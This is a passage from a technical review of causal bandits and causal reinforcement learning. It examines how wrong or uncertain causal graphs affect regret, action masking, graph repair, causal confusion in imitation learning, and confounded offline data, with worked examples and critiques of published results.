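HAC-UCB adapts to whether the graph is right, but when the graph is wrong, its regret guarantee is worse than UCB's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that some tradeoff is unavoidable, because no algorithm can always match UCB's regret of order √(AT) and also achieve C-UCB's order of √(|Z|T) whenever the graph is right.

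The proof compares two worlds that look almost the same. In both, some values of Z are good, with an average reward of 3/4, and the others are bad, with an average of 1/4. Action 1 leads to a good value slightly more than half the time, so its average reward is 1/2 + Δ for some small Δ. Every other action leads to a good value exactly half the time. In the first world the graph is right, so the other actions average 1/2 and action 1 is best.

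In the second world, one of the other actions has a direct effect that the graph omits. This effect raises the action's average reward to 1/2 + 2Δ, making it the best action. The worlds differ only in the rewards from that action, so a learner can tell them apart only by trying it. Detecting a difference of order Δ takes about 1/Δ² trials.

Any of the A − 1 other actions could be the exception, so a learner needs to try each of them about 1/Δ² times to get UCB's protection. If the graph is right, each trial loses Δ in reward, for a total loss of about (A − 1)/Δ. With 100 actions, a million rounds and Δ = 0.01, the learner makes 99 × 10,000 trials and loses 0.01 on each, or 9,900 in total. This is close to √(AT) = 10,000, so checking for exceptions cancels the benefit of the correct graph. A learner that skips the checks keeps the benefit but misses the exception in the second world.

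Bilodeau and colleagues left open how good a compromise could be. Liu and colleagues showed that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the product of the regret guarantees for a right graph and a wrong one must be at least AT, unless the guarantee for the wrong graph is itself linear in T. They achieve this bound with an existing method, dynamic balancing, which runs C-UCB and UCB side by side and assigns each a regret limit that it should stay within if its assumptions hold. If one algorithm's average reward falls too far below the other's to be consistent with its limit, the method stops using it but can return to it later.

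The table shows what these results imply for 100 actions, two values of Z and a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret if the graph is right | Regret if the graph is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C-UCB | 1,400 | proportional to T |
| HAC-UCB | 1,400 | 447,000 |
| Dynamic balancing, set to match C-UCB | 1,400 | 71,000 |
| Dynamic balancing, set to a compromise | 5,000 | 20,000 |

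Liu and colleagues attribute dynamic balancing's advantage over HAC-UCB to its alternation between C-UCB and UCB. HAC-UCB follows C-UCB continuously until its test fails, and the losses from that period can account for most of its regret. Dynamic balancing uses UCB in some of the rounds from the start.

The best choice from the table depends on how likely the graph is to be correct. By the table's worst-case figures, the compromise has lower expected regret than UCB if that probability is above about 67%, and the setting that matches C-UCB has lower expected regret than the compromise only above about 93%. These thresholds are rough because they rely on worst cases, but they suggest that an engineer needs considerable confidence in a graph before relying heavily on it.

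### Doing without the graph

*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) shows that learning an uncertain graph first and then exploiting it can be the wrong plan. In the paper's setting, the learner can fix the values of up to m variables in each round. The reward depends directly on k of the variables, called its parents, but the learner does not know which ones.

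Their proof uses a system of switches that are all off unless something turns them on. Turning on the k parents turns on every other switch too, and only this combination earns a reward. The best action leaves every switch on, so it reveals nothing about which ones matter. To find the parents, the learner has to try other combinations, which earn nothing. An algorithm that identifies the parents as reliably as uniform testing does must have linear regret in such systems. The researchers note that the conflict would be weaker if the switches also varied at random, because the best action would provide some information about the parents.

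Their algorithm needs k but not the graph. If m is at least k, every action that gives the parents their best values is optimal, whatever it does to the other variables. The algorithm draws a random set of actions large enough to contain an optimal one with high probability, and runs UCB on that set. One experiment runs for 10,000 rounds with eight variables, each with three possible values. One variable is a parent, and each action sets three variables. There are 1,512 possible actions, and one in eight is optimal. The formula for the size of the random set gives 37, and a set that size misses every optimal action with a probability of about 0.7%.

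In that experiment, the regret was more than 20 times lower than for UCB on all actions or for RAPS, which first identifies the parents. But Shahverdikondori and colleagues tested a modified version of their algorithm that also counts each reward as a sample for every other action whose settings match the observed values. This again pools samples across actions, which they acknowledge can cause high regret in some systems. The result is therefore not a clean test of the algorithm in the theorem.

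An error in k can also bring back the original problem. If the reward in this example had two parents and the learner assumed one, only about 1.2% of the actions would be optimal, assuming a single best combination of the parents' values. A random set of 37 actions would miss all the optimal ones about 64% of the time, in which case UCB would never find one. The researchers offer a second algorithm for unknown k, which draws new sets of actions in successive phases. They prove that no algorithm can match the known-k guarantees for every k at once. All their results assume no hidden variables.

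Other methods for unknown graphs make stronger assumptions. *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (2025) combines passive records with experiments in a linear system with Gaussian noise, and adjusts the records for confounding by observed variables. Shahverdikondori and colleagues also describe a method for linear systems that learns part of the graph and limits the chance of missing an edge. Bilodeau and colleagues mention that de Kroon, Belgrave and Mooij tried to find a suitable Z by using causal discovery during the run. The resulting estimates were biased, so the method was not guaranteed to converge on the best action.

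*Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (Avery, Pendse and Jensen, 2026) studies the opposite situation, where the edges are known but the probabilities attached to them are not. Its method uses a structural equation model that allows for a range of possible mechanisms. The method evaluated policies more accurately than traditional approaches, especially when that range was wide, and learned policies with low variance. It finds an optimal policy if the model is "sufficiently well-specified", a condition that an important missing edge could violate. The method therefore addresses uncertainty about an edge's strength, not the failure in the heater example.

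### From single rounds to control over time

The impossibility result also applies to control. A bandit is a control problem in which the state never changes, so any algorithm for general control problems must also handle bandits. No such algorithm can get both the full benefit of a correct graph and full protection against a wrong one. A controller can also fail in the same way as C-UCB. If it never tries an action, it collects no evidence that its model undervalues that action.

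A loss of 0.2 per round adds up to infinity over unlimited rounds, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it lowers the return by only 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, the loss cannot exceed 1 per round, whereas in an unstable control system the loss per step can grow without limit. In the earlier example with two missing couplings, the deviation grew by 10% per step, so the total loss grew exponentially instead of linearly.

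UCB's protection is harder to transfer to control systems because it relies on trying every action. A bad trial in a bandit affects only one round, but in a control system it can push the state far from rest and reduce the reward for many steps afterwards. A controller also has far more alternatives to try. With ten states and four actions, there are 4^10, or about a million, ways to assign an action to each state. Treating each of these policies as a separate action would make UCB's guarantee useless, so a practical controller has to share data between them, which requires further assumptions.

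HAC-UCB's test has a similar difficulty. Its tolerance is valid because each round is an independent trial of one action, but in control, successive rewards depend on each other, and an action's effect may appear many steps later. Also, switching to a policy without a graph helps only if that policy can recover from the state the causal policy leaves the system in.

Dynamic balancing may transfer more easily, because it compares the rewards that two algorithms earn instead of testing the graph. It was developed for reinforcement learning as well as bandits. A controller could alternate between a causal policy and an unguided one, running each for whole episodes, provided the system can be reset between episodes and can survive an episode under the worse policy.

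## Does it matter whether the graph is a rule or a hint?

C-UCB keeps losing reward because nothing it observes during a run can override its graph. Other designs rely less on any one graph, either by treating it as a hint or by spreading weight across several graphs. This reduces both the reward lost to wrong edges and the reward gained from correct ones.

### A mask on 900 repairs

*Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the graph as a rule. Its agent repairs a simulated communication network with 50 devices and 18 types of alarm. Alarms cascade, so a power failure might trigger a link alarm, which then triggers a clock alarm. At each step the agent clears one type of alarm on one device, so it has 900 possible actions. Its reward is the share of alarms that disappears, minus a penalty that grows with every step.

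In the causal graph, arrows lead from each type of alarm to the types it triggers. Before each action, the method deletes all silent alarms from the graph, sorts the rest so that causes come before their effects, and permits only the first K. The masked policy is

π_G(a | s) = m(a) × π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the unmasked policy gives to action a in state s, and m(a) is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for any other.

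Suppose the graph has the arrow from power failure to link alarm reversed, and K is 1. The link alarm now looks like the root cause, so the agent can clear only that alarm, and the power failure soon sets it off again. Clearing the power alarm would end the cascade, but the mask multiplies that action's probability by zero, so the agent never tries it and never sees the reward. More training improves only the choice among permitted actions, so the agent cannot discover that the mask is wrong while the mask is in place.

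Not every wrong edge has this effect, because the mask uses only the order of the alarms. If the graph leaves out a direct arrow from the power failure to the clock alarm but keeps the two arrows through the link alarm, the power failure still comes first. A larger K also gives some protection. With three active alarms and K = 3, the mask removes only silent alarms, so the arrows no longer matter. The paper's list of hyperparameters gives no value for K, so readers cannot tell how strict the mask was.

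### A bound that stays large when the graph is right

Cai and colleagues offer a guarantee that seems to link the policy's loss to the error in its graph. Let V* be the return under the true graph and V the return under the learned one. With R_max as the largest possible size of a reward, the theorem is

V* − V ≤ R_max / (1 − γ)² × (D + B)

D is the number of actions that exactly one of the two graphs permits, so it is zero when the masks match. B is the number that both permit. D + B is therefore the number of actions that at least one graph permits. That number is never below 1, so the bound never falls below R_max/(1 − γ)², even for a perfect graph.

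The experiments use γ = 0.99. With rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −100 and 100, so two returns can differ by at most 200. The table shows the bound when the true graph permits five actions.

| Actions the learned graph permits | D + B | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The same five | 5 | 50,000 |
| Only one of the five | 5 | 50,000 |
| Four of the five and one other | 6 | 60,000 |
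| Five others | 10 | 100,000 |
| All 900 | 900 | 9,000,000 |

The bound is the same for a perfect mask and for one that removes four of the five right actions, possibly including the best. It is largest for a graph that masks nothing, even though such a graph cannot remove the best action. So the theorem does not show that the loss shrinks as the graph improves.

The excess comes from a step in the proof that allows the two policies' probabilities to differ by 1 for every action that both graphs permit. Five such actions then contribute 5, although the differences between two probability distributions can never add up to more than 2.

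Under a stronger assumption, the bound can fall to zero as the error does. Suppose the learned mask removes actions that the right policy would take with probability p, and the masked policy spreads that probability over the remaining actions in proportion to their original probabilities. The rest of the proof then gives a maximum loss of 2 R_max p/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this is already 200 R_max when p is 1%, so the bound would be too loose to be useful for most real mistakes. Training under a mask can also change the policy in ways other than this redistribution.

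### Repairing the graph during the run

The method revises its first graph, using each repair as an experiment. After the agent clears alarm i, the method compares the later count of alarm j with the count it predicts without the repair. A difference suggests that i causes j, directly or through other alarms. A second stage removes an edge if doing so improves a score that rewards fit and penalises the number of edges.

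This can undo the reversed arrow in the example. The wrong graph implies that clearing the link alarm will also affect the power alarm. The agent can clear the link alarm, and when it does, the power alarm stays on. The method then drops the arrow, which leaves the power alarm with no cause in the graph and moves it to the front of the order. Unlike in the C-UCB examples, the agent is allowed to take the action that exposes the error.

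Cai and colleagues started some runs from a graph learned from 2,000 alarm records and others from a random graph. They scored the graphs by F1, which combines precision (the share of the graph's edges that are real) with recall (the share of real edges that the graph contains). A perfect graph scores 1. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as the underlying learner, F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.84 when runs started from the learned graph and from 0.19 to 0.84 when they started from the random one. Two other learners ended between 0.83 and 0.84. PPO's graph had reached 0.7 after 20 episodes. The paper reports precision and recall of 0.13 each for the random graph, which would give an F1 of 0.13 rather than 0.19. At least one of these figures is therefore wrong, but the improvement is much larger than the discrepancy.

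The true graph has 94 edges. The reported precision and recall imply that the learned starting graph contained about 51 of them and 15 false ones, while PPO's final graph contained about 78 true edges and 13 false ones. Almost all the improvement came from finding missing edges. The policy worked well even though about 16 true edges were still missing at the end.

In the paper's plots, the agents with masks earned more reward and needed fewer steps to clear the alarms than the same learners without a graph. Some of that gain may not come from causal information, because the mask removes silent alarms before it uses any of the graph's arrows, and an agent could do that without a causal graph. A baseline that masks only silent alarms would have separated the two effects.

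No run kept a wrong graph fixed, either, because every causal agent updated its graph. The agent that started with a random graph improved it so fast that it spent little time using a bad one. The experiment is good evidence that intervention can repair a bad graph, but it did not test whether a policy can tolerate one.

It is also unclear how strictly the program applied the mask. The hyperparameters include 512 steps of random sampling and an "ε-causal ratio" that the paper does not explain. If these settings let the agent occasionally try masked actions, the program enforced the mask less strictly than the formula does, and some of the repair may have depended on that.

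### A graph that only steers the search

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the graph as a hint, though not for control. It adds columns to a data table, such as the ratio of two existing columns, so that another program can predict a target more accurately. Its actions change the table but not the system the data describe, so Malarkkan and colleagues call the method causally informed rather than causal reinforcement learning. It is still relevant here because the learner makes a sequence of choices for reward and can override its learned graph.

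NOTEARS estimates the graph, and CAFE sorts the columns into direct causes of the target, indirect causes and the rest. Three Q-networks then choose a group of columns, an operation and, if the operation needs one, a second group. The graph influences the networks in two ways.

One is exploration. By default, CAFE follows the causal groups in 50% of its exploratory choices, follows the columns' statistical association with the target in 30%, and chooses at random in 20%. The causal share rises to 70% if recent scores are rising and drops to 40%, its minimum, if they are falling.

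The other is a bonus on the reward. CAFE multiplies an improvement in prediction by 1.5 if the new columns come only from direct causes and by 1.1 if they come only from the group the graph marks as unrelated. The bonus can settle a close decision, but columns from the unrelated group still earn more reward if they improve the prediction by at least 37% more than columns from direct causes, leaving aside two smaller terms for variety and complexity.

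An appendix reports how the score, where 1 is perfect, changes with the structural Hamming distance (SHD) between the learned graph and the true one. The last column of the table compares CAFE with a version that groups the dataset's columns at random.

| SHD from the true graph | Score | Compared with the true graph | Compared with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.798 ± 0.021 | −0.8% | +12.4% |
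| Over 2, up to 5 | 0.773 ± 0.025 | −3.9% | +8.8% |
| Over 5, up to 8 | 0.751 ± 0.031 | −6.7% | +5.7% |
| Over 8 | 0.728 ± 0.038 | −9.5% | +2.4% |

This is one of the closest published results to a curve of performance against graph error. The score falls by about 0.02 from each row to the next but stays above the score for random groups. Malarkkan and colleagues call this graceful degradation.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. In the last row, the advantage over random groups is about 0.017, less than half the standard deviation. Working back from the percentages gives the same reference scores in every row, about 0.80 for the true graph and 0.71 for random groups, so the table does not seem to compare each graph with baselines on the same data. Difficult datasets could produce both worse graphs and lower scores, which would result in much the same table. Deliberately damaging the graph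 on one dataset would rule that out.

Random groups are also a weak baseline. In a separate test, the gain over random groups was 2 to 6% when columns were grouped by their correlation with the target and 5 to 12% when they were grouped causally. If those figures carry over, a graph in the worst row, with a gain of 2.4%, may be no more useful than plain correlations.

The most important comparison is with a learner that has no causal guidance, which the SHD table does not include. Malarkkan and colleagues compare CAFE with such a method, GRFG, elsewhere in the paper. CAFE does better on 14 of 15 datasets in the main benchmark. It led by 4.3% when they hid one true cause of the target, and by 1.2% when they hid three. They conclude that the advantage shrinks but does not reverse. But in their list of failure cases, CAFE did worse than GRFG under hidden confounders, scoring 0.641 against 0.668.

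CAFE's scores on eight datasets were also about 3 to 17% lower when its graphs came from DAGMA, a faster discovery algorithm, than when they came from NOTEARS. On seven of the eight, the DAGMA scores were below those that the main benchmark gives for GRFG. The comparison with GRFG is imperfect because the two sets of results may come from slightly different test procedures, but it doesn't support the paper's statement that CAFE with DAGMA keeps substantial gains over methods based on correlation. CausalGDP, which also uses its graph as soft guidance, fell below its nearest unguided baseline when noise corrupted the graph.

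A hint can do this much harm because exploration is limited. CAFE stops after a fixed number of episodes, or earlier if its score stops improving. At least 40% of its exploratory choices follow the causal groups even when the groups are useless, which leaves fewer choices for finding something better.

CAFE also keeps and returns the best table it finds. It starts with the original table and replaces it only when a new one scores higher on validation data, so a bad choice wastes only one attempt. A controller that pushes a robot the wrong way cannot go back to the best state it has visited, so CAFE's gentle decline may not carry over to control.

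### Planning with many graphs

A policy can also account for uncertainty about the graph. Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, give each possible edge a probability instead of deciding whether it exists. Their method, CADY, learns a model of how a robot moves that a planner uses to simulate many action sequences and pick a good one.

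CADY allows only edges from the current state and action to the next state. For Cartpole, with four state variables and one action, that leaves 20 possible edges and about a million graphs, compared with more than a quadrillion acyclic graphs on the same nine variables. To estimate how likely each edge is, CADY first trains a network that uses every input to predict every output. It then measures how much each input contributes to each prediction and converts the contributions into edge probabilities. These all stay between 2% and 98%, so no edge is ever completely ruled out or treated as certain.

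A second network makes the predictions for the planner. Each time the planner calls it, CADY samples a new graph from the probabilities and hides the inputs that this graph leaves out.

A planner can choose the right action even if it gives the correct edge a small probability. Suppose it wants to warm a room by 2 degrees. In graphs with an edge from the heater to the room, it predicts a rise of 2 degrees per kilowatt. In graphs without the edge, the heater changes nothing. If the planner minimises the average squared miss, the graphs without the edge add the same amount whatever it does, so they don't affect its choice. It chooses the correct 1 kilowatt even if the edge has a probability of 2%. A hard mask without the edge would have removed the heater from consideration.

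The recovery is less complete if the objective also penalizes heating. With a penalty of 0.16 per kilowatt, in the same units as the squared miss, the best choice becomes 1 − 0.02/p kilowatts, where p is the probability of the edge.

| Probability of the edge | Power chosen |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 kW |
| 50% | 0.96 kW |
| 10% | 0.80 kW |
| 5% | 0.60 kW |
| 2% | 0 kW |

The planner barely reacts to moderate doubt, but at 2% it leaves the heater off, as if the edge were missing.

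Murillo-González and colleagues compared the full distribution over graphs with a single fixed graph, repeating each task ten times. The fixed graph lowered performance by 3.2% on Cartpole and by 5.8% on Pusher, where a robot arm moves an object to a target. Pusher is the larger system, with 20 state variables and seven motor torques. Both losses are small, and the paper does not report how much the fixed graph differed from the true one.

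Most of the other tests compare CADY with PETS, a set of neural networks that use all inputs. When one sensor froze early in a run, CADY's performance fell by 1.6 percentage points less than PETS's on Cartpole and by 6.1 points less on Pusher. In simulated navigation with a wheeled robot, both models used the same planner, and the researchers varied its settings. The table shows the share of successful runs at some of the noise levels they tested.

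| Noise in position estimates (variance) | Easier route, CADY | Easier route, PETS | Steep route, CADY | Steep route, PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 45% | 68% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 75% | 28% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 40% | 3% | 15% |

CADY did better than PETS in most conditions, but PETS did slightly better on the steep route at the two higher noise levels. On the easier route, PETS succeeded twice as often with a noise variance of 0.2 as with no noise. Something other than noise must have lowered its success rate, so the comparison probably overstates CADY's advantage. Besides lacking a graph, PETS also differs from CADY in size and design.

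These experiments damaged the robot's sensors and controls but not the graph distribution, so they do not show what happens when CADY assigns a high probability to a false edge. This could easily happen, because an input can help predict an outcome without causing it, as the thermometer did in the heated room. On Cartpole, the estimated probabilities mostly matched the true graph, but one real edge, from the pole's angular velocity to the cart's velocity, received too low a probability.

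Drawing a new graph at every call can also hide instability that the planner would detect if it kept one graph for the whole simulation. Take the earlier example of two states with couplings of 0.6 that destabilise each other, and suppose each coupling has a probability of 50%. If the planner redraws the couplings at every step, their average strength is 0.3, and the average simulated deviation shrinks by 20% per step. If it draws them once per simulation, a quarter of the simulations contain both couplings throughout, and in those the deviation grows by 10% per step.

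Posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to graphs, keeps one graph for longer. The learner draws a graph and its strengths at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for them until the episode ends. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it when an expert knows some of the edges. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its bound on the average regret over K episodes of H steps is

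(H^(5/2) × N^(1 + Z/2) × d_Y + √(H × 2^(d_X − η))) × √K

Here d_Y is the number of state variables, d_X the number of state and action variables together, N the number of values each can take, and Z the limit on parents per variable. The first term comes from learning strengths when the graph is known. The second comes from not knowing the graph, and it depends on η, the number of parents the expert can name for every state variable.

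With d_X = 20 and no known parents, the factor √(2^(d_X − η)) is 1,024. With four known parents for each variable, it falls to 256. The value of η is the smallest number of parents the expert knows for any variable, so naming ten parents of one variable and none of another leaves the factor at 1,024. The learner does not have to guess in advance the parents the expert leaves out.

The bound averages over systems that the learner's starting beliefs allow, so it does not cover an expert who is wrong. Suppose a variable has three true parents, the limit Z is 3, and the expert names one false parent. The false parent takes one of the three places, so no graph the learner can sample contains all the true ones. A higher limit would leave room for them but would make the bound's first term larger.

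One variant of CAFE also uses several graphs. It runs NOTEARS on ten resampled copies of the data, adds results from another discovery method, and weakens the causal bonus where the graphs disagree. This raised the score by 0.002 to 0.011 on four datasets. The gain may be small because CAFE could already ignore its graph.

### How much trust to give the graph

The network repair task makes it easy to quantify the trade-off between treating the graph as a rule and treating it as a hint. Suppose exactly one of the 900 actions fixes a fault, and the graph marks five as candidates. The agent picks at random from those five in a fixed share of its attempts and from all 900 in the rest, and it doesn't remember which actions have failed. The table shows the average number of attempts it needs to fix the fault.

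| Share of attempts that follow the graph | Graph right | Graph wrong | Graph right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 20% | 24 | 1,125 | 135 |
| 50% | 10 | 1,800 | 189 |
| 90% | 6 | 9,000 | 905 |
| All (hard mask) | 5 | never succeeds | no finite average |

When the graph is right, following it half the time doubles the attempts needed from 5 to 10. When the graph is wrong, always following it can take unlimited attempts, while following it half the time takes twice as many as using no graph. A correct graph saves so many attempts in this example that using it as a weak hint still gives most of the benefit. An agent that is 90% sure of its graph does best by following it in only about 18% of its attempts. If it follows the graph in 90% of them, it does no better than with no graph.

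Other tasks would give different numbers. If the graph narrowed ten actions down to five, it could at best halve the search, so following it, whether strictly or loosely, would help much less.

An agent that remembers its failures can do better than any fixed share. It can try the five candidates once each before moving on to the others, so a wrong graph wastes at most five attempts. This works only if one attempt is enough to judge a candidate. With noisy rewards, the agent needs many trials before it can dismiss the graph, and HAC-UCB's switch to plain UCB showed how long that can take.

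Attempts outside the graph can also be dangerous. In the table, an agent that follows a correct graph half the time makes about five repairs that the graph did not suggest, and each might interrupt service on a live network. Cai and colleagues cite the risk of too much exploration in real networks as a reason to use a mask. Their argument holds if the graph is correct, but with a wrong graph the mask blocks harmless repairs as well as harmful ones, and the fault remains.

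None of these studies tested a rule, a hint and a distribution over graphs on the same task with the same wrong graph, so the ranking of the designs is inferred mostly from how they work. Practical experience cannot settle the ranking yet either. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (January 2026) reports no known real deployment in which an agent explicitly used a causal graph to learn faster while operating. Murillo-González and colleagues did run CADY on a real wheeled robot, but the robot used a model trained beforehand in simulation.

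## What happens when the policy learns the wrong causes from its data?

The policies discussed so far received a causal graph from an expert or a discovery algorithm. A policy trained without a graph can still act on a wrong causal model, because its network's reliance on certain inputs amounts to an assumption that those inputs should cause its actions.

### A driver that waits for its own brake light

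In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images showing the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

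Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, and the light follows the brake by one image. A policy that copies the light differs from the driver's action on two of the 600 images each minute, one when braking starts and one when it ends. It is right on 99.7% of images and would do as well on new recordings of the same driver. But when the policy drives, the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on, so the car never brakes.

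The policy treats the brake light as a cause of braking, which reverses the edge in the true causal graph. This error doesn't show up in the recordings because the driver's previous action affects both the light and the next action, since braking lasts several seconds. Once the policy drives, the light depends on the policy's own previous action instead of the driver's.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in five simulated control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs. Networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as those without it, or never reached it. On the video game Pong, the extra input improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but lowered the reward. The paper also cites a driving simulation in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them,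 but covered a distance of 145 instead of 269. Choosing the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant choosing the one that drove worse.

Causal discovery from the recordings would not have helped. In MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the policy receives three inputs. Two are true causes of the expert's action, and the third, the previous action, is misleading. Once de Haan and colleagues accounted for the previous state and action, each input shared at most 0.027 bits of information with the expert's next action, and the misleading input shared the most. The PC algorithm would conclude that none of the three is a cause. As with the perfect thermostat, the data violate faithfulness, here because the past almost fully determines the current state.

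### One network for every candidate graph

Their remedy trains a single network that contains a policy for every possible set of causes. A graph G is a list of zeros and ones, one for each input, and the policy is

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Multiplying the inputs by G hides the ones it marks as irrelevant. The network f also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden input from one that is zero. G is random during training, so f learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any subset of inputs. G can still be changed after training, unlike the action mask in the network repair task.

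The demonstrations cannot identify the best graph, so the method runs experiments. In one version, it draws a graph, runs that graph's policy for an episode and records the return. A linear regression then estimates how much each input raises or lowers the return, and the next draw favours inputs with positive estimates. MountainCar has 3 inputs and therefore 8 graphs, but Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and 16,384 graphs. The regression makes this manageable because it estimates one weight per input instead of one return per graph.

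The other version collects the states in which the candidate policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and scores each graph by how well its policy matches the expert's answers. A pedestrian ahead with the brake light off would be such a state, because only the policy that relies on the view of the road would brake.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions of the method identified the true causes. The policy needed tens of trial episodes to approach the reward of a network that was never given the previous action. On MountainCar, which deducts a point per time step, the method scored −137 after 30 trial episodes and −140 after 20 expert queries. DAgger, a standard method that queries the expert about states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries for similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

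De Haan and colleagues plot the leading graph's reward over time and do not list returns for each graph, but one of their baselines runs the same kind of network with every input switched on. This baseline was also trained with inputs hidden at random, yet it scored clearly lower than the selected graph on both tasks. Hiding inputs during training was therefore not enough, and the policy also had to stop using the wrong input.

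The method assumes that each input is either a cause or a distraction. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together by a fixed rotation, scores fell to −145 with trial episodes and −165 with expert queries. For Atari games, another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 separate features. Trial episodes then restored the lost reward on Pong and one other game, but expert queries were ineffective. The researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of reward.

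Later work has mostly looked for remedies that need no experiments. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues worked in simple settings and relied on interaction with the environment. It uses the term "copycat problem" for the most common form of the error, in which a policy repeats the expert's previous action. Its remedy is an adversary, a second network that tries to detect the misleading cue. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports better results than earlier remedies. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two more remedies, both for driving. One hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, and the other penalises the policy for using leaked information about past actions.

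According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often lowers performance. *BPP* identifies copying past actions as only one cause. A long history contains many other irrelevant patterns that happen to fit the demonstrations, and a remedy aimed at the previous action doesn't address them.

### False cues in the agent's own experience

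An agent that learns by trial and error can also pick up false cues. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and little at night, because human activity changes with the time of day. The car may learn to treat brightness as a sign of traffic, and that cue fails when a big event brings heavy traffic at night.

Their method, RSC-SAC, breaks such correlations by altering recorded states. It replaces one variable, such as brightness, with its value from another state that differs strongly in that variable but little in the rest. A dynamics model with a learned causal graph predicts what would happen next. The policy then trains on a mixture of real and altered experience using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control.

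Ding and colleagues built eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which a correlation present in training changes at test time. The table shows their results averaged over the eight tasks, scaled so that SAC scores 1 under training conditions.

| Method | Training conditions | Changed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| SAC trained with uniform random noise in the state | 0.95 | 0.32 |
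| RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Ordinary robust training gave no protection, because it makes small random changes to every variable, and these do not produce a bright, empty road. Removing the causal graph lowered RSC-SAC's score from 1.02 to 0.51 on one driving task and from 1.04 to 0.87 on another. The researchers did not test RSC-SAC with a wrong graph, so how much that would lower its score is unknown.

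The method relies on being able to change one variable without contradicting the others. In the heated room, swapping thermometer readings between records would produce warm rooms with cold readings, and the policy would learn to rely less on a sensor it needs. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their swaps sometimes break real causal relations and lower performance. RSC-SAC worked well when it altered 20 to 70% of the data, but above 80% its reward dropped sharply even under training conditions. The team tested it only on states with few variables.

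### When the data leave out a cause

None of these remedies can select a cause that is missing from the data. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Pong. An expert player who can see the opponent's paddle hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner trained on these games without seeing the opponent overestimates the value of centre shots.

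Suppose the opponent is stuck in half of the rallies (the numbers here are invented). When the opponent is stuck, a centre shot wins 90% of the time and a corner shot 80%. Otherwise, a centre shot wins 10% of the time and a corner shot 60%. The expert plays the better shot for the situation in 90% of rallies.

| Shot | Win rate in the expert's records | Win rate if the learner always plays it |
|---|---|---|
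| Centre | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 |
| Corner | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 |

In the records, the centre shot looks 20 percentage points better than the corner shot, but it is actually 20 points worse. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that selecting the records of one action also selects the hidden circumstances in which the expert chose it.

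More records reduce the random error in the learner's estimates but not the bias. With 100 records of each shot, the estimated advantage of the centre shot has a standard error of about 6 points, which falls to 0.6 points with 10,000 of each. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, call conventional model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" in this setting, meaning that its estimates do not converge on the true effects.

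The bias in the records grows gradually as the expert uses the hidden information more, but the learner's win rate drops suddenly. If the expert ignores the opponent, the records show the true win rates. As long as the expert matches the shot to the opponent in fewer than 70% of rallies, the corner shot still looks better and the learner's win rate stays at 0.70. Above 70%, the ranking flips and the learner's win rate falls to 0.50.

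One response to a hidden confounder is to find a proxy, an observed variable that carries information about it. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues simulated decisions such as a doctor's choice of dose, where the doctor reacts to a patient's unrecorded sensitivity. As confounding became stronger, the standard policy's reward fell, while the reward of a policy that used a proxy stayed high. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos also rely on proxies, and roughly require that a proxy respond differently to different values of the confounder. For example, Pong's scoreboard would not work as a proxy if it carried no information about the opponent's position.

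### Planning for the worst case

Li and colleagues' method, Causal DQN, needs no proxy. It modifies the deep Q-network (DQN) so that it learns a lower limit on each action's long-run return instead of the return itself:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × (average recorded reward + γ × average next value) + P(not x | s) × (a + γ × lowest value of any state)

P(x | s) is how often the expert takes action x in state s, and a is the lowest possible reward. The records include the outcome of x only when the expert took it, so for all other cases the formula uses the reward a and the worst next state.

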